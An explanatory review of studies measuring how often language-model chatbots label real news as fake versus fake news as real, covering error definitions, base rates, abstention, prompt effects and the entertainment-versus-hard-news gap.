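# Language models that label real news as fake: how uneven the errors are, why they occur and how to measure them

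## What counts as labelling real news as fake too often?

People now often use large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, for informal fact-checking. Readers paste in a headline and ask whether it is true. Researchers run collections of articles through the same models with automated moderation in mind. The model returns a verdict, often with brief reasons, but it can accept a fake story as real or label a real story as fake.

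In January 2026, hours after US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, the magazine Wired asked several chatbots about the raid. ChatGPT answered, "That didn't happen." Perplexity, an AI search engine, also rejected the story and put such claims down to "misinformation or hypothetical scenarios". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus pointed out in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Google's chatbot did not make the mistake. According to CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism asked ChatGPT the same question two days after the raid and got the right answer, because this time it searched the web.

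One wrong answer proves that the error happens, but it doesn't show how often, or whether the same chatbot would have accepted a made-up raid as real just as readily.

### Who asks, and what they ask about

Many of the people asking chatbots whether a claim is true are ordinary social media users. On X, users reply to a post by tagging Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, and asking "is this true?" Grok's answer appears publicly under the question. *Hey chatbot, is this true?* (2025), an Agence France-Presse article in The Star, linked the habit to platforms' cuts in human fact-checking. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) cites an earlier count of 1,555,275 such requests in English to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025.

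The task comes in three common forms, and results from one do not carry over automatically to another.

In the article form, the model reads a full news story. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (Lai, 2026) gave four models the text of real stories from GossipCop, a collection of mostly entertainment coverage, and asked them to "determine whether it is real or fake". Each model returned a label, a credibility score between 0 and 1 and a one-sentence rationale. The models had no web access and no information about the publisher, so the set-up resembles a first-pass moderation screen. An article contains many claims, and the single label covers all of them.

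In the headline form, the model gets a line or two of text. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, tested ChatGPT (then running a version of GPT-3.5) on 40 political headlines, half true and half false. For each headline, they told ChatGPT that they had seen something today making the claim and asked whether it was likely to be true. One true headline reported that Donald Trump had pledged to pardon some of the January 6 Capitol rioters. ChatGPT answered that Trump had made no recent public statement about such pardons as of its knowledge cutoff in 2021, the date after which its training data held little or nothing. The researchers coded that answer as "false".

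In the claim form, somebody has already picked out the assertion to check. Since February 2026 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) has put neutrally worded questions about circulating claims to ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models, just before publishing its own articles on them. It logged 39 major errors in five months. Only about four of them were denials of something real, such as Grok's answer that Reform UK had not said it would keep free prescriptions in Wales. The rest were mostly AI-made pictures that a chatbot accepted as genuine, or footage that it assigned to the wrong event. That ratio does not show that chatbots rarely doubt true claims. Full Fact was mostly looking at claims it was about to debunk, so the chatbots had few true ones to deny. (Google also objected that the charity had tested out-of-date models through a developer channel.)

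### Fake, false, misleading, unreliable

People use "false" and "fake" loosely, including in test sets. A statement is false if it does not match the facts. An item is fake if somebody made it up, such as an invented news story or an AI-generated photograph of an event. A genuine item can therefore carry a false claim. Full Fact looked at genuine footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates that was circulating with a wrong caption. Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled the footage AI-generated. A scorer judging the caption would count a rejection as correct, but one judging the footage would count it as a real item labelled fake. Scorers therefore have to decide what the item is before they count errors.

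"Misleading" covers material that may be authentic, or even accurate, but leaves a wrong impression. Chatbots can also apply this label wrongly. The German broadcaster DW checked a photograph of a girl begging for food in Gaza, which Grok had identified as a 2014 picture of a Yazidi girl in Iraq. Grok treated the photograph as authentic but wrongly rejected the post's claim about it. Full Fact's *Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv* (2026) describes a different kind of error, in which Grok insisted that a real photograph of the fire was made with AI.

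"Unreliable source" is a judgement about a publisher, and an unreliable publisher can still run a true story. Lai gives the example of the National Enquirer, a tabloid that broke the story of the politician John Edwards's affair, which mainstream outlets had at first declined to pursue. A model that rejects a story because of its publisher may be applying a sensible rule of thumb and still be wrong about the story.

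### The two errors

With the item and the label settled, every verdict falls into one of four cells.

| | The item is in fact fake | The item is in fact real |
|---|---|---|
| **The model labels it fake** | correct flag | false positive |
| **The model labels it real** | false negative | correct pass |

From here on, "positive" means that the model labels an item fake or false. A false positive is a real news item or true claim that the model labels fake, and a false negative is a fake item or false claim that it labels real. The false-positive rate is the share of all real items that the model labels fake, and the false-negative rate is the share of all fake items that it labels real. Recall on fake items is the share of fakes that the model labels fake. If the model has to decide every case, recall and the false-negative rate add up to 100%.

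Papers differ on this, and the difference can reverse a finding. Lai uses the convention above, and DeVerna and colleagues likewise score ChatGPT on how well it identifies false headlines. But a study of how well a system confirms true claims may well treat "true" as the positive answer, so a real story called fake would appear in its tables as a false negative. Wack and Warren avoid the problem when describing readers' beliefs by calling doubt about an accurate post "incorrect rejection" and belief in an inaccurate one "incorrect acceptance".

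The four cells leave out abstention, a common kind of answer in which the model replies "unsure" or "not enough information" instead of giving a verdict. Abstention can change the error rates a lot, as DeVerna and colleagues found when they ran the same 40 headlines through GPT-3.5 in four ways. The counts in the middle columns are for true, unsure and false, in that order.

| How they asked | 20 true headlines | 20 false headlines | False-positive rate |
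|---|---|---|---|
| Open question, website, 2023 | 3 / 13 / 4 | 0 / 2 / 18 | 20% |
| Open question, developer interface, 2024 | 1 / 19 / 0 | 0 / 12 / 8 | 0% |
| "True" or "False" only, 2024 | 7 / 0 / 13 | 2 / 0 / 18 | 65% |
| "True" or "False" with reasons, 2024 | 8 / 0 / 12 | 2 / 0 / 18 | 60% |

A range from 0% to 65% on the same material is hard to explain as noise, even with only twenty true headlines, each of which moves the rate by five points. The website and the developer interface also did not run identical systems, but that is hard to credit with the whole range. Counting or dropping "unsure" answers also changes the results within a single row. In the 2023 run, ChatGPT called 4 of 20 true headlines false, or 20%. Without the unsure answers, the figure is 4 of 7, or 57%. Dropping them from the 2024 run with the open question gives 100% accuracy on the nine remaining headlines.

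Someone also has to decide which answers count as unsure. Three of the researchers coded ChatGPT's replies by majority vote. They coded the pardon answer as "false". In a fairly similar answer, ChatGPT was "not aware" of a judge's order that Senator Lindsey Graham testify, and they coded that one as "unsure". Their agreement was good (0.79 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect), but changing a few borderline decisions would shift a rate that depends on four headlines.

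Some detectors score an item before labelling it, and label it "fake" if the score is above a threshold. If a model scores items from 0 to 1 for how likely they are to be fake, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 can only reduce the number of real stories it flags and can only increase the number of fakes it misses. Two teams could therefore test the same model and report opposite imbalances because they used different thresholds. With chatbots, the threshold is usually hidden. Lai asked for a credibility score but counted errors from the real-or-fake label, so each model in effect set its own threshold.

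### What "more often" can mean

Suppose a model has a false-positive rate of 10% and a false-negative rate of 30%. Whether it labels real news as fake more often than it labels fake news as real depends on the base rate, which is the share of items that are fake. The base rate is 50% in a balanced test set and 5% in the stream of posts in the right-hand column below.

| | Test set, 50% fake | Stream, 5% fake |
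|---|---|---|
| Items in total | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Real items | 500 | 9,500 |
| Real items called fake | 50 | 950 |
| Fake items | 500 | 500 |
| Fake items called real | 150 | 150 |
| Fake items caught | 350 | 350 |
| Share of "fake" flags that are right | 350 of 400 (88%) | 350 of 1,300 (27%) |

Both columns show the same model and the same number of fakes, but the stream contains more real news than the test. Missed fakes outnumber wrong flags by three to one in the test, while the stream has more than six wrong flags for every missed fake. A moderator who opened every flagged item in the stream would find that nearly three in four were real news.

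So "more often" can refer to rates or to counts. The rates (10% against 30%) describe how the model treats an item of each kind, while the counts (950 against 150) describe the mistakes people will encounter. The two rates determine the base rate at which the counts are equal. If *b* is the base rate, wrong flags make up 0.10 × (1 − *b*) of all items and missed fakes make up 0.30 × *b*. These are equal when *b* is 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.30), or 25%. Below that base rate, most of this model's errors are real news flagged as fake, and above it, most are missed fakes.

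The same reversal appears in real data. DeepSeek-V3.2, one of the models Lai tested, labelled 249 of 1,421 real entertainment stories fake, a false-positive rate of 17.5%. On a separate set of 347 fake entertainment stories, its recall was 51.3%, so it missed about 169 (48.7%). The model made more wrong flags than misses, but it was nearly three times as likely to miss a fake story as to flag a real one. These figures come from one run, and 94 of the 249 wrong flags disappeared when Lai ran the same prompt again.

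The base rate to assume depends on who chooses the items. DeVerna and colleagues note that trusted content is far more abundant online than misinformation, so a tool that scans everything will meet a low base rate of misinformation. The mix seems more even among posts that users stop to question. Wack and Warren collected Grok's answers to such questions from January and February 2026. Of the 19,042 posts that Grok called true or false, it called 51.4% true. Those verdicts include Grok's errors. When the researchers had Perplexity judge a sample, it agreed with 84% of the "true" verdicts and 80% of the "false" ones that it could resolve. The hypothetical model above would therefore probably behave much as it did in the balanced test if people used it to answer "is this true?", and much as it did in the stream if a platform ran it over every post.

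### Three claims that need separate evidence

"Too often" also needs a point of comparison, and researchers who report that models over-flag real news may have any of three in mind.

- **Overall imbalance:** the model labels real items fake at a different rate from the rate at which it labels fake items real.
- **Group gap:** the model labels one kind of real news fake at a higher rate than another kind.
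- **Miscalibration:** the probabilities that the model attaches to its verdicts do not match how often those verdicts turn out to be right.

Each of these problems needs its own evidence. In Lai's test, GPT-5.2 called 20.9% of real entertainment stories fake and 12.1% of real hard news. That difference is a group gap, however many fakes the model caught. A respectable average can also conceal a group gap. For example, a false-positive rate of 10% could be 2% on political news and 18% on celebrity news, if the test holds equal amounts of each. An overall imbalance does not establish that a model leans towards the answer "fake". Separating such a leaning from an inability to tell true from false requires other measures, called the criterion and d-prime.

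A model's calibration depends on the mix of real and fake news it is labelling. Suppose the model in the worked example gave each of its "fake" verdicts a confidence of 88%. That figure would be accurate in the balanced test, but only 27% of the model's "fake" verdicts would be right in the stream, even with the same threshold.

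## Do language models make this error more often than the reverse?

The results don't support a general rule that language models mistake real news for fake more often than the reverse. Researchers have found imbalances in both directions. In one test, ChatGPT failed to rate many true headlines as true but rated no false headline as true. In several others, the models correctly labelled most real news but missed a large share of the fake news. Few studies report both error rates for the same model on comparable items, and many of the models tested are now out of date.

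### The 40 political headlines

The clearest case of over-flagging is the 2023 run by DeVerna and colleagues. In response to an open-ended question, GPT-3.5 labeled 4 of the 20 true headlines false and none of the 20 false headlines true.

Four errors against none is a small difference with so few headlines. The simplest textbook margin of error doesn't work here, because it gives a count of 0 out of 20 no uncertainty at all. The Wilson interval avoids that problem. For an observed share *p* among *n* items, its limits are

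(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 4 of 20 this gives a range of 8% to 42%, and for 0 of 20 a range of 0% to 16%. The two ranges overlap. A direct calculation also leaves room for chance: if four wrong verdicts had fallen at random among the 40 headlines, all four would have landed on the same side about 11% of the time.

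The 2023 run shows much more clearly that GPT-3.5 was unsure far more often about true headlines than about false ones. It was unsure about 13 of the 20 true headlines (a range of 43% to 82%) and 2 of the 20 false ones (3% to 30%), and those ranges don't overlap. But the run doesn't establish that the model called true headlines false more often than it called false ones true.

The 2024 runs suggest that when GPT-3.5 is unsure but has to choose, it mostly guesses "False", whether the headline is true or false. Allowed only "True" or "False", it rejected 13 of the 20 true headlines (a false-positive rate of 65%) but accepted only 10% of the false ones (the false-negative rate), a gap too large to put down to chance. In that year's open-question run, it had been unsure about 19 of the 20 true headlines, so at least 12 of the 13 it later rejected were ones it had been unsure about. It had also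 been unsure about 12 false headlines, and it labelled at least 10 of those "False" when it had to choose.

Two features of the headlines limit how far this result generalizes. DeVerna and colleagues note that their false headlines were older than their true ones, so the model's training data was more likely to cover the false stories than the true ones. The headlines also came from an earlier study, which had balanced them for partisanship, believability and likelihood of being shared. The true headlines were therefore no easier to believe than the false ones, which is not typical of news. The test shows that one early model, relying on its training data, over-flagged recent and rather surprising political news.

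### Tests in which models missed more fakes

A competition at Pennsylvania State University in spring 2024 produced the opposite pattern. *Have LLMs Reopened the Pandora's Box of AI-Generated Fake News?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes how 110 participants used chatbots to write 252 fake news stories. Another 84 people each judged nine of the fakes and nine of 35 real articles without using the internet. GPT-4o judged the same stories at three randomness settings, and the majority verdict counted as its answer.

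GPT-4o caught only about 60% of the fakes, no better than the human judges. On real articles it did 68% better than they did. People performed about equally well on both kinds of story, but GPT-4o was much stronger on the real ones, so its typical mistake was to accept a fake. (In the paper's charts "positive" means real.)

The human judges did the over-flagging in this competition. If "68% better" is a ratio, they recognised at most about 60% of the real articles, because 1.68 times that share is already 100%, so they called at least two in five real articles fake. Wang and colleagues think the competition itself made the judges suspicious, since the organisers had told them to expect fakes.

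The researchers attribute GPT-4o's strength on real articles to the large amount of real news in its training data. That is plausible, but it also means the comparison was uneven, because the real articles had appeared in the press, while the fakes were newly invented and no model could have seen them. In the headline test, the true items were the less familiar ones.

*Fact-checking AI-generated news reports* (2025) also predicted that models would do worse on false claims, because true claims are more likely to appear in training data. Models from the GPT family and the Chinese GLM family generally did. When they reached the right verdict for the wrong reasons, the claim was often false, so some of their successes on false claims were weaker than they looked.

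Two further studies show a similar imbalance. In *Fake news detection by large language models*, Leonova, Fedyanin and Chkhartishvili (2025) of the Trapeznikov Institute of Control Sciences in Moscow found that models were highly accurate on reliable news but frequently wrong about false news. In Lai's test, the newer model DeepSeek-V3.2 was far more prone to miss a fake story than to label a real one fake.

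Tests on the archive of PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, show less clearly which error is more common. PolitiFact rates claims on six levels, from "True" to "Pants on Fire". *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier attempts to reproduce those ratings. In one of them, Emma Hoes, Sacha Altay and Juan Bermeo (2023) found that GPT-3 was right nearly 70% of the time when they reduced the scale to true or false. On the full scale, it gave the correct rating to only 10% of "True" claims, against 47% of "Mostly True" ones. The 10% doesn't necessarily mean that GPT-3 often called true claims false, because rating a "True" claim "Mostly True" also counts as a mistake on the six-level scale. The overall accuracy of nearly 70% doesn't show which error was more common either.

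Dorian Quelle and Alexandre Bovet took 500 claims from each of the six levels for *The Perils & Promises of Fact-checking with Large Language Models* (2023). According to the same review, their models' accuracy ranged from 0% to 86% depending on the level. A different mix of levels could therefore change the overall score substantially, even with the same model.

In 2025, DeVerna and colleagues tested 15 newer models on more than 6,000 PolitiFact claims and let them answer "Not Enough Information". Without search or supplied documents, the standard models scored between about 0.1 and 0.3 on macro F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that gives each rating equal weight. These scores are poor, but they only measure how well the models matched six ratings, so they don't show whether the models erred by being too trusting or too suspicious. The average also leaves out "Not Enough Information".

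### Newer models

More recent studies give detailed figures for one kind of error and little on the other. *LiveFact* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used 737 news events from November 2025, so that most models could not have memorised the answers. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote claims about each event, and the researchers checked them. The models being tested judged each claim as real, fake or ambiguous from a set of dated news headlines supplied with it.

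With evidence up to the day of the event, GPT-5.2 judged 1,390 fake claims as follows:

| GPT-5.2's answer | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fake | 1,157 | 83.24% |
| Ambiguous | 147 | 10.58% |
| No answer | 83 | 5.97% |
| Real | 3 | 0.22% |

The model almost never accepted a fake claim. Most of its mistakes came from excessive caution. For example, the supplied evidence contradicted a claim that a senior US diplomat had privately demanded the release of exactly 200 Palestinian prisoners, but the model labelled the claim "ambiguous". Xu and colleagues count unanswered and ambiguous cases as false negatives, which gives a false-negative rate of 16.55%. The rate is 0.22% if only fake claims labelled real are counted.

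They broke the errors down this finely only for fake claims. GPT-5.2's overall accuracy of 76.25% on all 4,392 claims implies that it was right about 73% of the time on the real and ambiguous claims combined. That figure can't be used to estimate a false-positive rate, because the errors may include real claims labelled ambiguous, ambiguous claims labelled real, and refusals, as well as real claims labelled fake.

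Newer models caught far more fake news articles than older ones in *Many Ways to Be Fake* (Wang, Koneru and colleagues, 2026). The researchers generated 6,798 fake articles by several methods, from plain invention to small distortions of true stories, and gave every model the same real-or-fake prompt. GPT-4o caught between 1% and 29% of the articles, depending on the method, while GPT-5.1 caught between 41% and 89%. Gemini 2.0 Flash caught between 2% and 24%, and Gemini 3 Flash, on its lowest thinking setting, caught between 49% and 93%.

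The test contained no real articles, so the newer models' higher scores do not show that they are better at telling real from fake. A model that called every article fake would have scored 100%. The newer models may be better at spotting false details, more inclined to answer "fake", or both. GPT-4o's results also varied greatly with the material. It caught about 60% of the competition's fakes but never more than 29% in this test, although both tests come largely from the same research group.

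Combining studies doesn't show which error GPT-5.2 makes more often, because the studies tested it under different conditions. In Lai's test, it called 20.9% of real entertainment stories fake, and in *LiveFact* it called 0.22% of fake claims real. But Lai gave it full articles, no evidence and two possible answers, while *LiveFact* gave it short claims, relevant evidence and three possible answers.

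Wack and Warren's data on Grok allow a rough estimate of how common each error is in everyday use. Out of every 1,000 definite verdicts in early 2026, Grok called about 514 posts true and 486 false. If Perplexity, which Wack and Warren used to judge a sample, was always right, then 16% of Grok's "true" verdicts (about 82) accepted a false post, and 20% of its "false" verdicts (about 97) rejected a true one. Grok would then have rejected 18% of the 529 true posts and accepted 17% of the 471 false ones, making the two errors about equally common. However, Perplexity is also built on language models and may make some of the same mistakes as Grok. The estimate also leaves out posts that either system could not resolve.

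### The results side by side

The table first lists the studies that show which error is more common, then two that measured only one of the errors. A dash marks a cell without a comparable figure.

| Study and date | Model | Material | Real items called fake | Fake items called real | Abstentions | More common error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeVerna and colleagues, 2023 run | GPT-3.5 | 40 political headlines, open question | 20% | 0% | 65% of real, 10% of fake | Real called fake, but within chance |
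| DeVerna and colleagues, 2024 run | GPT-3.5 | Same headlines, "True" or "False" only | 65% | 10% | None | Real called fake |
| Wang and colleagues, 2024 | GPT-4o | Real articles and AI-assisted fakes | Lower than for fakes | About 40% | – | Fake called real |
| *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports*, 2025 | GPT and GLM models | True and false claims | Lower | Higher | – | Fake called real |
| Leonova and colleagues, 2025 | Several models | Reliable and false news | Low | Frequent | – | Fake called real |
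| Lai, 2026 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Entertainment articles | 17.5% | 48.7% | None | Fake called real |
| Wack and Warren, early 2026 (estimate) | Grok | Posts that users questioned on X | 18% | 17% | Left out | About equal |
| Xu and colleagues, 2026 | GPT-5.2 | Claims with supplied evidence | – | 0.2% | 17% of fake | Unknown |
| Wang and colleagues, 2026 | GPT-5.1 | AI-written fake articles only | No real items | 11–59% | – | Unknown |

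Missed fakes are the more common error in more of the table's rows, but counting rows is a poor way to settle the question. The rows come from different models, and the researchers chose the fakes in very different ways. With the same model, cruder fakes would lower the share of fakes missed (fifth column), and odder real stories would raise the share of real stories labelled fake (fourth column).

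### When models judge people's honesty

Research on lie detection is a useful comparison because psychologists have long separated accuracy from truth bias, the tendency to believe statements. They measure truth bias as the share of all statements, honest or not, that a judge calls truthful. If half the statements are lies, a judge with no bias would call about half of them truthful.

With simple prompts, language models tend to judge too many statements truthful. *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (Markowitz and Levine, 2026) describes an earlier study in which GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard called almost every statement truthful. A prompt meant to make them suspicious barely changed this, and they stayed strongly truth-biased when the researchers told them the actual proportion of lies. However, the bias can reverse with different material. In another study, Gemini 1.5 Flash too often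 judged people's opinions of their friends truthful, but far too often judged people to be lying in videos where they denied cheating.

In their own experiment, Markowitz and Levine gave four models 700 statements, about half of them truthful, including hotel reviews, courtroom testimony and interviews about cheating. They had the models judge each statement by one of seven theories of deception, with or without passages from the relevant research, which produced 39,200 judgements. The models were right 54.6% of the time and called 58.3% of the statements truthful.

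Those two averages determine both error rates. In a balanced set, the share of truthful statements labeled truthful equals accuracy plus truth bias minus 50%, which here is 62.9%. So the models labeled about 37% of truthful statements as lies and about 54% of lies as truthful.

The choice of theory had little effect on accuracy, which stayed between 50.9% and 58.8%, but a large effect on how often the models called statements truthful. They called 88.1% of statements truthful when following truth-default theory, which holds that people normally tell the truth and expect others to do so. They called only 32.2% truthful when following the verifiability approach, which treats a lack of checkable details as a sign of lying. By the same arithmetic, they would have rejected between 3% and 11% of truthful statements under truth-default theory and between 59% and 67% under the verifiability approach.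 A researcher who had tried only one of these instructions would have reported a strong bias and might have mistaken it for a property of the models.

*What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger, 2025) found a similar sensitivity to the prompt. With a simple prompt, the models, including larger ones, classified most texts as honest. With chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason in steps before answering, they classified too many texts as deceptive.

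These results apply only partly to news. Velutharambath and colleagues define a lie by what the writer believes, so a person who thinks the sun circles the Earth is lying when they argue that it doesn't. The models often treated factual correctness as a sign of honesty, which is a mistake in that task but is what a fact-checker should look at. A judge of news can also check claims against evidence, while a judge of hotel reviews usually has only the text. The tasks are most similar when a model assesses a news story from its wording alone, without search or any knowledge of the event.

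### What separates the results

The option to answer "unsure" strongly affects how many errors a model makes, but it doesn't determine which kind. GPT-3.5 went from no false positives to 65% when it lost that option. GPT-4o also had to choose between real and fake in Wang and colleagues' 2026 test, but it missed most of the fakes. Models also differ in how readily they use the option. When Xu and colleagues supplied only evidence from at least three days before each event, about 84% of the claims were impossible to settle. The Chinese model Qwen3-32B gave the appropriate answer 83% of the time, mostly "ambiguous". Meta's Llama-3.3-70B did so 24% of the time, because it kept giving verdicts that the evidence couldn't support.

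Recency matters at least as much. In *RealFactBench* (2025), GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 70.07% on items from before 2024 to 48.74% on the newest ones, which came after its training data ended. Overall accuracy doesn't show which error grew, but the earlier tests suggest that the answer depends on whether the unfamiliar items are true or fake. In DeVerna and colleagues' headline test, the model did badly on the true items, which were newer, while in the Penn State competition the model did badly on the fakes, which were new.

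That explains which group is affected, but not why GPT-3.5 rejected unfamiliar headlines while GPT-4o accepted unfamiliar articles. Length is one possible reason. A model with no record of an event has little except the claim itself to judge a headline by. A full article adds names, quotations and a journalistic style, which can make an invented story look normal. The 2026 results of Wang and colleagues fit this account. GPT-5.1 caught 87% to 89% of the articles built around a single false statement but only 41% to 60% of those that distorted true facts. Part of that gap may come from the labels, because the researchers labeled articles as fake based on how they had produced them, and some contained only slight distortions.

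Full content doesn't always make a model more likely to accept a story as real, though. *Detecting and Explaining Fake News Short Videos with Multimodal Content* (2026) describes a model that labelled a genuine video of a construction accident fake, calling such an injury "highly improbable". It rejected another genuine video partly on the grounds that 29 February 2024 did not exist. These two examples don't show how often such errors occur, but they suggest that plausibility may matter more than length, since a model can accept an ordinary-sounding fake and reject a strange but real event. A fair test would give one model the same stories as headlines and as full articles, with real and fake items matched for age and plausibility. None of the studies here did that.

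The prompt has the best experimental support of any factor, because researchers have changed it while keeping the model and the items the same. The headline test and the lie-detection experiments both show large shifts when the prompt changes. Smaller changes in presentation also matter. In the Penn State competition, GPT-4o recognised real articles more reliably when it judged them one at a time than when it received all 18 stories together.

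The age of the evidence limits all of these comparisons. The results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o are now mainly of historical interest, and the old imbalances may not persist, since GPT-5.1 detected far more fakes than GPT-4o. Among the newer models, only DeepSeek-V3.2 has measured rates for both errors on the same kind of article, and the estimate for Grok depends on another chatbot's judgement. The figures for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash come from separate tests of real and fake items, under different conditions. None of these studies covers any generation of GPT, Claude or Gemini after GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.

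## Which kinds of real news are flagged most?

The best-measured difference is between entertainment news and hard news. Two of four recent models called real entertainment stories fake roughly twice as often as real hard news, while the other two rarely called either kind fake. Older detectors, trained specifically to spot fake news, had much more trouble with real articles that a chatbot had reworded. Researchers have also compared results by speaker's gender, language and topic, but they either found only small differences in false positives or did not count false positives separately.

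### Entertainment news and hard news

Lai's test used real articles from the GossipCop collection: 1,421 entertainment articles, mostly about celebrities' private lives, and 379 hard-news articles on subjects such as crime, court cases and institutions. One entertainment headline was "Brooke Burke Files for Divorce from David Charvet After Six Years", and one hard-news headline was "Toxicology Report Reveals High Fentanyl Concentration in Prince's Body". Both are about celebrities, which is typical of GossipCop, so the hard-news group does not represent ordinary political or economic reporting.

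Lai's neutral prompt simply asked whether each article was real or fake, without mentioning genre or defining "fake".

| Model | Entertainment articles called fake | Hard-news articles called fake | Gap in percentage points (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 17.5% | 7.4% | 10.1 (6.8 to 13.4) |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.9% | 12.1% | 8.8 (4.9 to 12.7) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.5% | 1.3% | 0.2 (−1.2 to 1.5) |
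| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.2 (−0.8 to 1.2) |

Chance is very unlikely to explain the gaps in the first two rows. For Claude and Gemini, the results rule out a gap of more than about 1.5 points, but an entertainment story could still be twice as likely as a hard-news story to be labeled fake. Claude called only about five hard-news articles fake and Gemini about three, which is too few to reliably detect a difference of that size.

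DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.2 often rejected the same stories. DeepSeek called 249 entertainment articles fake, and GPT-5.2 called 297 fake, including 135 of the same ones. If the models had erred independently, the overlap would have been about 249 × 297 / 1,421, or 52 articles. Something about certain stories evidently leads both models to the same error, although each also rejected many stories that the other accepted.

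Lai treats the models' credibility scores as further support. GPT-5.2 gave entertainment articles an average of 0.785 and hard news 0.848. DeepSeek's averages were much closer, at 0.940 and 0.951, and are hard to reconcile with its verdicts. Even if DeepSeek gave a perfect 1 to every entertainment article it called real, the 17.5% it called fake would need to average about 0.66 to produce an overall average of 0.940. DeepSeek may sometimes have used the score to state its confidence in the verdict, so the real-or-fake labels are safer evidence.

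Whether a flag counts as a false positive depends on the collection's own labels, and nobody checked the real articles one by one. *FakeNewsNet* (Shu, Mahudeswaran and colleagues, 2018) describes how the labels were assigned. The fact-checking site GossipCop rated stories from 0 to 10, and the almost 90% that scored below 5 were labelled fake. To get enough real stories, the researchers counted everything published by the entertainment site E! Online as true. Some of the "false positives" may therefore be correct flags on stories that E! Online got wrong. Such stories are unlikely to explain a ten-point gap, though, because Claude and Gemini would have had to miss nearly all of them.

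Lai used DeepSeek-V3.2 to sort the articles, with a prompt that described entertainment gossip as "exaggerated, emotionally vivid, hyperbolic" and hard news as having a "factual, neutral tone". The two groups therefore differ in tone as well as subject, and either could contribute to the gap. DeepSeek was also one of the four models tested, so if it found an article exaggerated, it could have both sorted it as entertainment and labelled it fake for that reason. Two human coders checked a sample of 400 articles, and their agreed labels matched DeepSeek's 93% of the time. GPT-5.2 showed a similar gap even though it wasn't used to sort the articles.

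The articles are also old. Shu and colleagues described the collection in 2018, so the stories, and perhaps even their labels, may be in current models' training data. Error rates on new celebrity news could be quite different.

### The two models without a gap

Claude and Gemini rarely reject real celebrity news, but this could be because they call almost everything real. Lai reports recall on fake items only for DeepSeek-V3.2, so the results don't show whether Claude and Gemini are better at telling real news from fake.

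Some older models accepted most GossipCop stories as real, including many fakes. *FactGuard* (2025) reports that GPT-4o-mini had an F1 score of 0.909 for real stories in this collection and 0.472 for fake ones. F1 combines the share of stories of each kind that the model identifies with how often it is right when it gives that label.

F1 tends to be lower for whichever kind of item is rarer, so the gap between those scores is not enough to prove that the model was lenient. Its overall accuracy of 84.5% helps to fill in the picture. If *c* is the share of all items that were fakes it caught, and *e* is the share it got wrong (15.5%), the F1 score for fakes is

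2*c* / (2*c* + *e*) = 0.472,

which makes *c* about 7%. From there, the model must have missed fakes at a higher rate than it rejected real stories if more than about 8% of the test items were fake. In GossipCop as a whole, 24% are.

Claude and Gemini are much newer, and Gemini 3 Flash doesn't accept everything as real, since it caught many of the AI-written fakes in the 2026 test by Wang and colleagues. But that test used different material. Testing Claude and Gemini on the 347 fake entertainment articles Lai already has would show how well they detect fake celebrity news.

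### Rewriting entertainment stories as hard news

Entertainment journalism has a livelier tone than hard news, which might lead models to label it fake. To test this, Lai had DeepSeek-V3.2 rewrite 50 of the real entertainment articles in a hard-news style, then gave both versions to all four models. If tone were the main cause of the errors, the models should have labeled the rewrites fake less often than the originals.

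GPT-5.2 called 11 of the original articles fake (22%) and 16 of the rewrites (32%). DeepSeek called five articles fake in each version. Claude went from one to two, and Gemini from none to one.

GPT-5.2's increase is too small to show that a hard-news style increases its errors. The model changed its verdict on nine articles, seven from real to fake and two from fake to real. If both changes were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 18% of the time. DeepSeek's total stayed the same because it corrected three of its five errors and made three new ones. But 38% of its wrong flags in the main test disappeared when Lai ran the neutral prompt again, so about two of the five might have changed without any rewriting.

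Besides changing the tone, the rewriting cut the average article from 231 words to 139 and removed nearly half of its named people, places and organisations. Lai checked ten rewrites by hand and found the key facts intact in nine. But a story with fewer names and details may look less credible, which could cancel out any benefit from a calmer style. The experiment is good evidence that tone is not the whole explanation, but it doesn't measure how much tone contributes.

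One pair of articles fits that interpretation. GPT-5.2 classified a report about legal filings involving the Kardashian family as fake, and it did the same with the rewritten version, which had most of the entertainment framing removed.

### Asking for an entertainment fact-checker

Lai also tried four alternative prompts. One reminded the model that people can often verify celebrity events through public records and official statements. Another told it to pick out the factual claims before judging them, and a third combined the two. The fourth gave the model the role of "a fact-checker with expertise in entertainment journalism".

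Only the expert role looked promising in the first trials, and only for DeepSeek-V3.2. Lai then reran all 249 entertainment stories that DeepSeek had wrongly labeled fake, using both the neutral prompt and the expert prompt. With the neutral prompt, DeepSeek labeled only 155 of them fake the second time, even though its randomness was set to zero. The expert prompt corrected 77 of those 155, or 49.7%.

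The improvement doesn't seem to come from DeepSeek simply labelling more articles of every kind as real, which should have lowered its recall on fake ones. Its recall on the 347 fake entertainment articles was 51.3% with the neutral prompt and 53.9% with the expert prompt, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The correction rate probably overstates the expert prompt's benefit, though. DeepSeek's verdicts are unstable, so another run with the neutral prompt would probably have cleared some of the 155 stories too. Lai also re-ran only the stories that DeepSeek had originally called fake. The expert prompt might lead DeepSeek to wrongly call some of the other 1,172 fake, so the new overall false-positive rate is unknown.

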